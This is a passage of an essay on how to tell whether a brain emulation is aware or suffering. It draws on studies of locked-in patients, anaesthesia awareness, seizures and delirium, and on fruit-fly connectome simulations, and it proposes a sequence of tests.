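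Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association, and 103 of them either did not reply or left out the answers needed. The share of happy members would be 28% if all 103 were unhappy and 89% if all were happy. The true share is probably well inside those limits, but people who are depressed or have nobody to help them reply may be less likely to take part.

A follow-up study has a similar problem. In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013. According to Graham, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of their disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013. This is good evidence that people can adapt, but it includes only those who survived and answered both surveys.

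Outsiders' guesses cannot replace these surveys. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) write in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients rate their quality of life more highly than carers and relatives assume. Graham's explanation is that healthy people who imagine a disability focus on what they would lose and underestimate how much they would adapt. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* adds that relatives may know how a patient would judge life as a whole but overlook how the patient feels from moment to moment.

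People's wishes about treatment are also a poor guide to how they would feel. Graham cites a survey in which 82% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. But most of the locked-in respondents said they were happy, even though 58% of them did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

Outsiders can also underestimate distress. Most of the locked-in people who reported pain in the French survey had not told clinical staff about it. If staff miss pain in people who can communicate, they presumably miss more in people who cannot.

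Graham concludes that nobody should assume covertly aware patients have lives not worth living. The surveys support that conclusion, but they don't show that 72% of such patients are happy. The locked-in respondents could talk to their families, and most valued those relationships, but a covertly aware patient whom everyone takes to be unconscious can't talk to anyone.

### Awareness during surgery

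Drugs can produce the same isolation for a few minutes or hours. A patient under general anaesthesia who has also received a muscle relaxant cannot signal that the anaesthetic has failed. The isolated forearm technique, which *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* traces to Tunstall in the 1970s, leaves one hand able to move. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the forearm, then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

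*General Anesthesia* reports that about 5% of patients respond just after a doctor inserts the breathing tube, and that the share is higher among younger patients. Sanders and colleagues (2017) found a similar rate, with 12 of 260 patients at six hospitals squeezing on command. Five of the 12 squeezed again to indicate that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

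Anyone relying on those later interviews would have concluded that nobody had been aware or in pain. The same mistake is possible with a brain emulation. If a team restores an earlier saved state and the emulation then reports no bad memories, that report is no evidence of what happened in the erased run.

With only 12 responders, the true share in pain could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. Patients in these studies do not spontaneously move the free hand to alert staff. Perhaps most are calm, or the anaesthetic lets them follow an instruction but not start a movement themselves. In either case, a patient's failure to move the free hand is poor evidence that they are unaware.

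### Decoding mood and chronic pain

Electrodes implanted in the brain can record from the same place for days or months, long enough to capture changes in mood. Sani and colleagues (2018), in *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*, studied seven people with epilepsy who already had such electrodes and who occasionally filled in a mood questionnaire. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's data and showed that it could track changes in that person's mood, mainly from activity in regions involved in emotion.

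Shirvalkar and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to chronic pain in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*. Four people with severe pain from nerve damage rated it several times a day for months while implants recorded from the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex. Decoders predicted each person's pain scores from these recordings, mostly using sustained changes in the orbitofrontal cortex. These changes tended to differ from the brief activity seen when the researchers provoked pain, so a test based on a signature of acute pain could miss chronic pain even in the same person.

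Both studies are small, and predicting scores better than chance is much easier than reliably detecting whether someone is distressed now. Each decoder also relied on one person's own reports for training. Without those reports, the software cannot distinguish changes in the recording that go with low mood or pain from those that go with sleepiness or the time of day.

A person with ALS could perhaps train a decoder while still able to answer with eye movements, and carers could use it after the person lost that ability. But the disease may change the brain in the meantime. Spüler notes that the dominant EEG rhythm slows in some completely locked-in patients, and by then the patient could no longer correct a decoder that had stopped working.

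## Which measures can be taken in a brain emulation

Models of the fruit fly's brain are the closest thing to a brain emulation so far. Most of the clinical measures would fail on them because the models leave out parts of the animal that the measures depend on.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would be a simulation. If it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The report rated existing brain models on ten properties, and none scored highly on all of them.

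### A model of the fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Their model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*₀)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

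Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input the neuron receives. When *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, *g* jumps in each neuron that the firing neuron connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of connections between them. The jump is positive if the firing neuron's predicted chemical messenger is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single connection, and took the rest from the connectome and earlier work.

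When researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar in a simulated fly brain, the signal always reached a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube. After they shuffled the connection strengths, the signal reached that neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring.

The model made 164 predictions that could be checked in real flies, and 91% were right. Most came from a screen of 106 cell types, few of which affected the motor neuron, so a prediction of "no effect" was usually correct. Excluding the screen, accuracy was 84%. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which matches the result for the screen alone (101 of 106).

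The model leaves out hunger and other internal states, long-range chemical signals, and the shapes of neurons. None of its neurons fire until someone stimulates it, and even strong sugar stimulation makes only 455 fire.

### A simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, shown alongside an animation of its simulated brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

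Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The software passes signals between the brain model and the body every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity in a handful of output neurons selects a movement, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body. Control programs trained to imitate real flies carry out the selected movement. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and the visual activity in the video has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

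An online critique, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the control programs produce most of the fly's behaviour. A short list of rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model, and the video would look much the same. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reported a preprint in which a neural network based on a worm's connectome controlled a simulated fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like the original, and so is a grimace on a simulated face if the grimace was already built into a control program.

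### The male connectome and the public demonstrations

HHMI Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, announced a map of the male fruit fly's whole central nervous system in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The journal article followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Unlike Eon's model, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord.

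Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations based on the map to games and gadgets. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes one virtual fly that parks a car and another that dances to "YMCA". In the demonstration closest to the subject of distress, Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the simulation to the video game *Doom*. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* quotes his explanation that damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons "as reinforcement". *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, calls this stimulus a punishment and adds that it alters the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Business Standard reports instead that killing an enemy triggers the dopamine signal and encourages the fly to kill again.

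Wormuth may have changed the program between the two accounts, or one of them may be wrong. Either way, a recording of two active dopamine neurons would not show whether the event was good or bad for the fly. Even finding out what role the signal plays would require testing whether the fly comes to seek or avoid whatever triggers it. According to PlayGround.ru, Wormuth says that an earlier version of the model failed tests of conditioning and that he has no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer.

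### Whether the virtual flies could suffer

Some people who watched the demonstrations worried that hobbyists were torturing flies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious and that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* was overtrained on one track and barely uses what it sees. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produces the behavior. The connectome gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell.

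These are good reasons not to take the videos as evidence of a fly's mind, but weaker reasons to think that nothing is felt, because a completely locked-in patient also has no working loop from sensation to movement. The crudeness of the models is a better reason to think so. In a model like Shiu's, almost nothing happens between stimuli, and nothing corresponds to being hungry or alarmed. Mineault is probably right about these flies, but his argument gets weaker with each feature that researchers add to the models.

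Like Mineault, Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, thinks the simulated flies are unlikely to be sentient. But he is uneasy that people are not taking the connectome seriously. He regards sentience as a matter of degree, and he notes that the connectome came from a living animal and might contribute to the design of future sentient software. He asks what people who treat a fly's connectome as a toy will do with a cat's or a human baby's. He does not want the experiments to stop, and he acknowledges that laboratories have killed countless real flies for both serious and frivolous purposes.

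### Larger brains and missing data

Detailed models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute's overview from May 2026 gives the example of a column of the visual cortex with 230,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons. Researchers have also run much larger models, some approaching the human brain in size, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility tests with simplified biology.

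Missing measurements now limit the emulation of a mouse brain more than computing speed does. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time, and researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. The hardware is a lesser difficulty, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, four to seven times as much as a single leading graphics processor has. Several processors would therefore have to share the work and exchange data quickly enough.

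The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. If researchers emulate a mouse before they have the missing data, they will have to guess many of the emulation's settings, so it will likely malfunction in its first test runs.

### What each clinical measure would need

| Measure | What the emulation must include | Main difficulty in reading the result |
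|---|---|---|
| Command-following test | Hearing or a substitute, language, memory, sustained attention | A fault in any of these causes a miss |
| Yes-or-no questions | The same, plus memories that someone can check | Answers about feelings remain uncheckable |
| Behavioural pain scale | A body with a face, limbs and voice, and nerves that detect harm | Control programs may produce the behaviour |
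| Stress hormones, heart rate | Glands, heart and circulation | These can change without felt pain |
| EEG or fMRI pain signature | A harmful stimulus and a model that converts activity into the measured signal | Errors in the conversion can create or hide the pattern |
| Resting EEG | Spontaneous activity and the same kind of conversion | Slow waves may come from wrong settings |
| Local-global sound test | Hearing, memory over several seconds, conversion to EEG | Some comatose patients also respond |
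| Glucose use on PET | A model of metabolism | The result only restates the simulated activity |
| PCI | A way to stimulate neurons and record the response | The human threshold may not apply |

The team could give an emulated human a command-following test by feeding a simulated version of the spoken instruction into the auditory nerve. It could then read the response from the neurons of the motor cortex, without a scanner or electrodes. But the emulation would still have to meet the test's other requirements, which some aware patients fail to meet. For example, an emulation whose memory lasted only two seconds could be terrified and still be unable to imagine playing tennis for half a minute.

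Behavioural scales need a body, and the designers have to decide how it responds to the brain. In Eon's fly, the team set that response by hand. A scale for infants would also need the muscles around the eyes and mouth, the brainstem circuits that control them, and a heel that can be injured. If the designers built in a grimace as a fixed reaction to tissue damage, the scale would measure their decision. The scale is useful only if the behaviour comes from the emulated brain, with the body adding as little as possible.

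EEG and fMRI signatures need an extra step that patients never require. For EEG, a program would have to add up the contributions of individual neurons, using a formula such as

voltage(*t*) = Σ *Lᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*t*)

where *pᵢ* is the current along neuron *i*, multiplied by the distance it flows, and *Lᵢ* depends on the neuron's position, its direction and the tissue between it and the electrode. Shiu's neurons are points without length or direction, so *pᵢ* doesn't exist for them, and a program would have to make up a substitute. fMRI needs a different conversion, from the activity of neurons to the flow of blood. With either method, researchers could adjust the conversion until a familiar pain pattern appeared. A team that had recorded the person's EEG during life could guard against this by fitting the conversion to ordinary sights and sounds, then leaving it unchanged for the pain test.

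PCI looks like the easiest measure to transfer. The team can stimulate a group of simulated neurons, record a 1 or a 0 for each neuron at each moment, and compress the result as with a patient. But the threshold of 0.31 comes from estimated activity at points on the human cortex, each of which represents many neurons. Replacing each point with 100 neurons that all behave identically would make the string of digits 100 times longer but add hardly any new patterns, so a PCI of 0.5 would fall to about 0.01 or less. If the 100 neurons fired irregularly instead, the value could rise. The same simulated brain could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what the team counts as a unit.

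The team could avoid this by converting the activity to EEG and then following the human procedure exactly, but it would again depend on the conversion. No threshold based on reports of experience exists for a mouse or a fly. In a silent model like Shiu's, the rule for recording a 1 also cannot be applied, because it requires activity to stand out from background fluctuations and the model has none.

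### What an emulation allows that a patient does not

A team that runs an emulation can record every variable in it. Shiu's model has little more than two variables per neuron. Saving them a thousand times a second, at four bytes each, would produce about one gigabyte of data a second. The same recording from a mouse-sized model, with 70 million neurons, would produce 560 gigabytes a second, so a team could not keep all of it for long.

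A team running a brain emulation would not have to record every measure during the first run, because it can replay the run. If the team saves the starting state, the inputs and the random numbers, and has the computer do its calculations in the same order, the emulation will go through exactly the same states again. The team can then record whatever it missed. A doctor cannot go back to the moment when a patient's face twitched and measure activity in the insula. However, a replay would also repeat any suffering, so the ethical rules for such runs have to cover replays.

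Using copies would remove the drift between blocks that probably distorted the classifier's results in the disputed EEG study. The team can start every trial from the same saved state, tell half the copies to imagine playing tennis and the other half to imagine walking through the house, and compare them. Identical copies with identical inputs do the same thing, so the team has to add small random variations to learn how reliable the difference is. However many copies the team runs, they all represent one brain, so the comparison can show that this brain distinguishes the two instructions, but not how often the test would be right in other emulations.

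The team can also switch off chosen neurons and see what changes. In their model, Shiu and colleagues silenced the 200 neurons most responsive to sugar one at a time and counted how many were needed for the feeding response. They did the same for water. They also tested six of the neurons the model identified as necessary by silencing them in real flies, and five proved necessary there too. If an emulation seemed to be in pain, silencing neurons could show whether the pain-like pattern depends on signals from the body or starts within the brain. As with anaesthetic cream in newborns, it would not show whether the pattern is felt.

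As a rough counterpart to the no-command control, the team could scramble the emulation's connections many times, run the complete test on each version, and count how often the marker still appears. If it appeared in most of the scrambled versions, it would reflect general features of the model, such as how excitable its neurons are, rather than the organisation of the original brain. The count would not give a true false-positive rate, because nobody knows whether a scrambled emulation feels anything.

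### What a marker can mean in software

Suppose a team has emulated a human brain accurately, converted the activity to EEG and measured a PCI of 0.5, a value typical of healthy people who are awake. Whether this is evidence of experience depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts, and the main theories disagree about whether computers can be conscious.

Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's states cause one another and not on what the system is made of, so an emulation with the same causal organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. Eon takes a similar view of a perfect simulation, according to Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*. The philosopher David Chalmers developed a well-known argument for functionalism in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that respond to every input in the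 same way. The person's behaviour never changes. It would be odd if the experience faded while the person went on sincerely describing it as vivid.

Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether experience is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs, or wetness, which a simulated storm does not produce. For a functionalist, a PCI of 0.5 in an emulation means roughly what it means in a patient, as long as the emulation reproduces the right details. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether those details stop at neurons and their connections or go down to individual molecules. A functionalist can therefore consistently believe that a perfect emulation would suffer and that today's virtual flies do not.

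Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives the opposite answer for conventional computers. It identifies consciousness with how much the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Neurons in a brain physically act on one another, whereas a conventional computer's processor reads numbers from memory, updates them and writes them back, using circuits that are connected in the same way whether it runs a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. The theory therefore implies that the computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. This is awkward for PCI, because the idea of measuring differentiation and integration comes largely from this theory. According to the theory, the team should have measured the integration of the chip rather than that of the simulated brain. The same emulation might be conscious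 on hardware in which each neuron was a separate physical circuit, even though its recordings could be identical to those from the conventional computer.

Others tie consciousness to living bodies. They think feelings evolved to help organisms stay alive by regulating their temperature, energy and chemistry, and a program has no such life to maintain. People who hold the strict version of this view would reject the PCI of 0.5 as evidence of consciousness even if the emulation had a complete simulated body, because simulating these processes doesn't keep anything alive. On a looser version, an emulation might be conscious, but only if it had a detailed simulated body with its own needs.

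All three theories predict the same recording, and the same words if the emulation says that it is in pain, because the program determines its output. No marker in the software can therefore favour one theory over another, which limits how far a positive result can raise the probability of awareness. Suppose a team assigns a probability of 50% to functionalism and 50% to theories on which this computer cannot feel anything. Suppose also that, if functionalism is true, the run has an even chance of being in an aware state, and that the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The probability of awareness is then 25% before the test and 47.5% after a positive result. Further positive results could bring it closer to 50%, but not above it.

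A negative result has no such limit. With the same figures, it lowers the probability of awareness from 25% to 2.5%, if the test is as sensitive in an emulation as in people.

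## Telling a suffering emulation from a malfunctioning one

When a team sees abnormal activity in a test run, the emulation may be suffering, malfunctioning, both or neither, and the team has to tell these four cases apart. A malfunction can cause suffering, as an epileptic seizure can cause terror, and an emulation that works perfectly can suffer because of its situation.

| Case | Rough human parallel | What the emulation would need |
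|---|---|---|
| No subject, so nobody feels anything | Deep general anaesthesia | Nothing for its own sake |
| A subject not in distress | A long seizure whose only symptom is slow thinking | Nothing urgent |
| Distress caused by the malfunction | A seizure that brings a fear of dying | Repair of the fault, or an end to the run |
| Distress caused by the situation | Paralysis in a patient whom everyone takes to be unconscious | A change in the situation, since repair alone would not help |

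These cases can overlap. An emulation with a faulty memory might be unable to work out where it is, and its fear would then have both causes. A run can also move from one case to another. If a fault is severe enough to prevent any experience, partly repairing it might produce a frightened person.

In several neurological conditions, a patient's behaviour, brain activity and feelings do not match. These conditions show which inferences about an emulation would be unsafe.

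### Crying without sadness

People cry during dacrystic seizures, a rare kind of epileptic seizure. *Epidemiological, Clinical and Electrophysiological Features of Dacrystic Seizures* (Blumberg, Oehl and colleagues, 2009) reports them in 6 of 6,374 people who had undergone long-term video and EEG monitoring.

*Dachristic Seizures with Left Mesial Temporal Sclerosis and During Wada Test* summarises a case that Tatum and Loddenkemper published in 2010. A 32-year-old woman had seizures in which she stared and cried without tears or feeling sad. Before operating, her doctors injected an anaesthetic that briefly disabled her left hemisphere, a standard way to test which side controls speech. She stopped speaking, her right side became paralysed, and she cried just as she did in her seizures. After surgeons removed her left amygdala and hippocampus, she had no seizures for more than two years.

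The anaesthetic suppressed activity in the hemisphere, yet it produced the same crying as a seizure. Perhaps both disabled a region that normally inhibits crying. Blumberg and colleagues mention this loss of inhibition as one possible explanation for crying seizures, but they think the crying is more likely an automatism, a movement that the seizure triggers without the person intending it. On either account, a fault in an emulation could make a simulated face cry when nobody is sad.

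Other patients do feel something. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, people occasionally report sadness during crying seizures, and *A Case Report of Dacrystic Seizures in the Psychiatric Emergency Services Department* lists a feeling of distress among the characteristics of these seizures. Seizures that cause laughter vary in the same way. *A clinical evaluation of gelastic and dacrystic seizures* (Bican Demir, Yılmaz Öz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the monitoring reports of 31 patients, 27 of whom laughed or smiled but had no crying seizures. Of these 27, seven laughed with mirth, eight laughed without it, and twelve only smiled. The researchers consider it debatable whether such seizures are emotions or automatisms. The answer may well differ between patients, and if it does, the behaviour alone cannot show what a person feels.

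### Seizures that cause fear

*Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind 27-year-old man who speaks English and Urdu. Hospital staff recorded four of his seizures. In each one he called for help, said he was about to die and begged someone to hold him. He spoke Urdu or English to his mother but only English to the staff, and he reminded his mother that she had already lost a daughter. An automatism could hardly have adapted to whoever was in the room, so he was very probably aware and afraid. Afterwards he remembered nothing and was astonished to hear himself on the video.

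Anyone who had only questioned him afterwards would have missed the fear, just as interviews after surgery missed the pain that patients had signalled during the operation. An alarm based on his EEG would also have been late, because in three of the seizures he began to speak about five to ten seconds before the scalp electrodes picked up any seizure activity.

Many people do remember such feelings. *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures* reports interviews with 100 people with epilepsy, of whom 55 recalled an experience from just before, during or just after a seizure. Forty-four reported emotions, including fear, anxiety or sadness. The 45 who recalled no experience may have felt nothing, or may have completely forgotten what they felt, like the man who begged his mother to hold him.

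The amygdala is an obvious place to look for fear, but a team that monitored only the emulated amygdala could miss fear that occurs without activation there. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* cites a study in which researchers electrically stimulated people's temporal lobes. Fear made up 84% of the emotional responses, and it mostly followed stimulation of the amygdala or the hippocampus. However, *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* describes a patient who felt fear during seizures while electrodes inside the amygdala showed no activation.

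### Crying that exaggerates a feeling

Some people with damage to the pathways between the cortex and the brainstem laugh or cry uncontrollably, a condition called pseudobulbar affect. *Pseudobulbar Affect*, a 2025 review, describes it as a disorder of emotional expression rather than emotional experience, but patients do not describe the crying as empty of feeling.

In *Pseudobulbar affect* (Finegan, Kleinerova and colleagues, 2025), 14 people who had both the condition and primary lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, answered questions about their episodes. Thirteen said they were overreacting to something that really was sad or funny, and nobody had episodes without a trigger. Only one described a heightened emotional state during the episodes. So for most of them, the outburst started from an appropriate feeling but was far stronger than the feeling.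 Patients who had more trouble with crying also reported a greater effect on their lives, so the faulty expression may itself have made them unhappy.

A similar fault could make an emulation sob in response to mild discomfort. The sobbing would not be a reliable measure of how bad the emulation feels, but the team would be wrong to dismiss it. They could look for signs of discomfort in the activity entering the faulty pathway, before the fault amplifies it.

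### Sandberg's remark about seizures

The activity in the test run described at the start resembled a seizure. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at the University of Oxford, commented on this possibility in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, which Robohub's *Whole brain emulation (WBE)* quoted on 22 February 2015. He thinks researchers should treat an emulated animal like the real one unless they have evidence against doing so. Ars Technica asked him what such evidence would look like.

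He gave two examples. If the electrical activity inside the emulation did not resemble the real animal's, that would suggest the simulation "is not close at all". If the emulation had the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, "we might also conclude there is likely no consciousness", but he added that the seizure case was "getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

His conclusion about seizures fits the best-known kind, in which the whole body convulses and the person usually loses consciousness, but it does not fit the man who begged to be held. *Nonconvulsive status epilepticus manifesting as bradyphrenia* (Weisfelt and van den Wijngaard, 2009) describes another patient it does not fit, also a 27-year-old man, who came to hospital after a first seizure. His only symptom was slightly slowed thinking, but his EEG showed generalised status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure involving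 both sides of the brain, so by Sandberg's rule he was probably unconscious.

Status epilepticus without convulsions covers a wide range of states. *Novel clinical features of nonconvulsive status epilepticus* distinguishes states in which the person is less conscious and responds less from states in which the content of consciousness changes. Coma is at the severe end. *Nonconvulsive and Electrographic Status Epilepticus in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (Gupta and Vasudevan, 2026) pooled studies of comatose patients who had EEG monitoring after cardiac arrest. About 22% had status epilepticus or closely related patterns. Most of these patients did badly, but some recovered.

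Sandberg's worry is therefore better supported than his conclusion. Seizure-like activity shows that something is wrong with the model, but whether the emulation could be aware depends on how much of the model still works. The man who feared dying had seizures that began on one side of the brain and left him able to recognise people and choose a language. A team could check how far the abnormal activity has spread and whether the rest of the model still responds to input in an organised way. If it does, the team should not assume that the emulation is unaware.

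Sandberg's other example is safer, because activity unlike the real animal's shows that the copy is poor. But a poor copy might still feel something, and the original animal's behaviour would then be a bad guide to what it feels.

Losing the ability to respond is also different from losing all feeling. Reuber and Kurthen (2011), in *Consciousness in Non-Epileptic Attack Disorder*, distinguish phenomenal consciousness, in which a state feels like something, from access consciousness, in which certain higher mental abilities are available. They review attacks that resemble epileptic seizures but occur without epileptic activity. People usually keep more of their experience during these attacks than during epileptic seizures that impair consciousness. Two emulations that thrash about in the same way could likewise differ in how much they experience.

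### What delirium is like

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that often follows surgery or infection in older people. It may be the nearest human parallel to a badly adjusted emulation, because the whole brain still works, but poorly. Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026), in *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, interviewed 77 hospital patients, aged 82 on average, soon after they recovered.

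Sixty-six recalled feeling confused, 52 had mainly been afraid or anxious, and 46 had seen things that were not there. One had believed the hospital was fake and the staff were murderers. The article's discussion section puts the share who could not recall the delirium at about a third, but the results suggest it was 11 of 77 (14%).

The malfunction caused much of this fear, but the patients' situation added to it. Staff had physically restrained three of the patients, who remembered massive fear and anger. *First Person Account COVID 19 Delirium in a Doctor* describes a doctor who spent more than two months on a ventilator and was very distressed at being unable to communicate. If an emulation is confused and nobody can understand it, repairing the confusion might remove only part of its distress.

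Patients' memories could exaggerate or understate the fear, but other researchers asked about distress while other patients were still delirious. *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium* reports that 76 of 118 patients (64%) were distressed at the first assessment. That is close to the 68% who remembered fear or anxiety in the interviews, although the patients and questions were different.

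These figures may not apply to quiet patients. Only 6 of the 77 people interviewed had been mainly still and unresponsive, while 45 had been restless. According to *Delirium in Palliative Care*, the quiet form of delirium is the most common among people with cancer, and treating teams often miss it. At one cancer centre, they missed 61% of the cases of delirium that a palliative care specialist diagnosed. An emulation that produces no output would be even easier to overlook.

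### A proposed sequence of tests

The following sequence adapts the controls and comparisons that researchers use with patients. It is a proposal, and nobody has tried it on an emulation. The table shows the result to expect at each step in each of the four cases.

| Step | No subject | Subject not in distress | Distress from the malfunction | Distress from the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the basic dynamics | Silence, noise or one rhythm throughout | Normal activity, or a limited fault | A fault in a brain that otherwise works | Possibly normal activity |
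| 2. Run the analysis with no command | Positives at the chance rate | Positives at the chance rate | Chance rate for command-following, but a distress marker may stay high | The same as for distress from the malfunction |
| 3. Scramble the wiring of copies | Any marker often survives | Little or no marker to lose | Marker mostly disappears | Marker mostly disappears |
| 4. Give graded harmful and harmless inputs | No orderly response, or reflexes only | Orderly response that fades afterwards | Marker already high, or a strong response to harmless input | Marker already high, with an orderly response on top |
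| 5. Silence pain pathways or simulate a painkiller | Marker may fall or stay the same | Little change | Marker falls if the fault causes pain | Little change |
| 6. Repair the model and ask it | No memory of experiences during the run | Memories without distress | Memories of distress that ended with the repair | Distress that continues after the repair |

The "no subject" column covers only runs in which the model is too broken to support a subject. If conventional computers cannot feel anything, an accurate emulation of a frightened person would still match one of the last two columns. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as expecting "no easy way to prove" that software can suffer.

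The team can check the basic dynamics by comparing the emulation's firing rates, rhythms and responses to simple inputs with recordings from the real animal or person. This shows whether there is a fault and how far it extends. The team can start with saved data, so the check adds no suffering unless they have to replay the run. An emulation with abnormal activity could still be aware, as the patient with slow thinking shows. Normal activity doesn't rule out distress either, since a lonely person can have an entirely normal EEG.

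The second step involves no stimulus, so every positive on a command-following test is a false alarm, as it is in patients. A positive on a distress marker may be correct, because an emulation that was frightened throughout the run would show the marker without any stimulus. To measure false alarms for a distress marker, the team would need recordings from a person who said at the time that they felt fine, ideally the person whose brain was emulated. The second step is harmless if the team analyses quiet stretches of an existing recording, but new runs would prolong whatever the emulation is going through.

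In the third step, a marker that survives in most of the scrambled copies probably reflects general features of the model. If the marker disappears, the team could misread the result in two ways. Scrambling can simply stop signals from spreading, as it usually did in the fly model, so the team should adjust the scrambled copies until their overall activity matches the original's. A marker can also depend on precise wiring and still be a reflex, as with the woman who cried without sadness, who presumably needed intact circuits for crying.

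Scrambled copies raise their own ethical problem, because each of a hundred copies could be a subject in a state that no brain has ever been in. Short runs would limit the harm. The team could also begin with ten copies, which are enough to reveal a marker that nearly always survives scrambling.

In the fourth step, the team applies inputs that range from a light touch to a hard pinch, along with sounds or flashes that are equally startling. An orderly response that grows with the harmful inputs but not with the startling ones shows that the emulation processes harm much as the real brain does. This is evidence of nociception, but not of pain. The marker's level before the first input may be more useful, because a high level at that point points to either distress that the inputs did not cause or a fault in the marker.

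This is the only step meant to cause pain if the emulation can feel it. The team should give the harmless inputs first and stop there if the emulation does not respond to them in an orderly way, since the team would then learn little from a pinch. Even if it does respond that way, light pinpricks like those given to newborns may be enough.

For the fifth step, Sandberg suggests a method unavailable to doctors. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be much better than real ones, because researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. The team could block those signals in one copy of the emulation and an equal number of unrelated signals in another, as a drug trial compares a painkiller with a placebo. If the marker falls only in the first copy, the marker depends on the pain pathway, though this would not show that anyone had felt pain.

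Silencing neurons can also produce the sign the team is trying to remove, as when the anaesthetic made the woman cry. If the team silences the neurons that drive the face, it repeats the mistake of giving babies a muscle relaxant without pain relief. If the marker does not change, the emulation may still be afraid, since fear does not need the pain pathway. Even so, this step is the most likely to reduce suffering, so a team that already suspects pain has good reason to try it before applying any harmful input. The main risk is that blocking the signals disturbs the rest of the model and causes a new fault.

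### Asking after repair

Delirium and seizures are informative because people recover and describe them, and the last step comes closest to providing that kind of evidence. But the team has to correct the settings in the emulation's current state, so that any memories it formed may survive. Restoring an earlier saved state would erase those memories.

An emulation's report that it remembers nothing would be weak evidence that nothing happened, as the case of the man with the fear of dying shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team thinks distress is 50% likely, that half of distressed runs leave a memory, and that an emulation never reports distress it did not have. A denial would then lower the probability of distress only from 50% to 33%.

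A denial would be more informative if the team checked whether the emulation was forming memories. The team could play a few distinctive sounds or words during the faulty run and ask about them later. If the emulation remembers the sounds and recalls feeling calm, its account is more credible than if it remembers nothing. The check could still miss suffering, because an emulation could remember a sound from a calm moment but forget the bad hour that followed.

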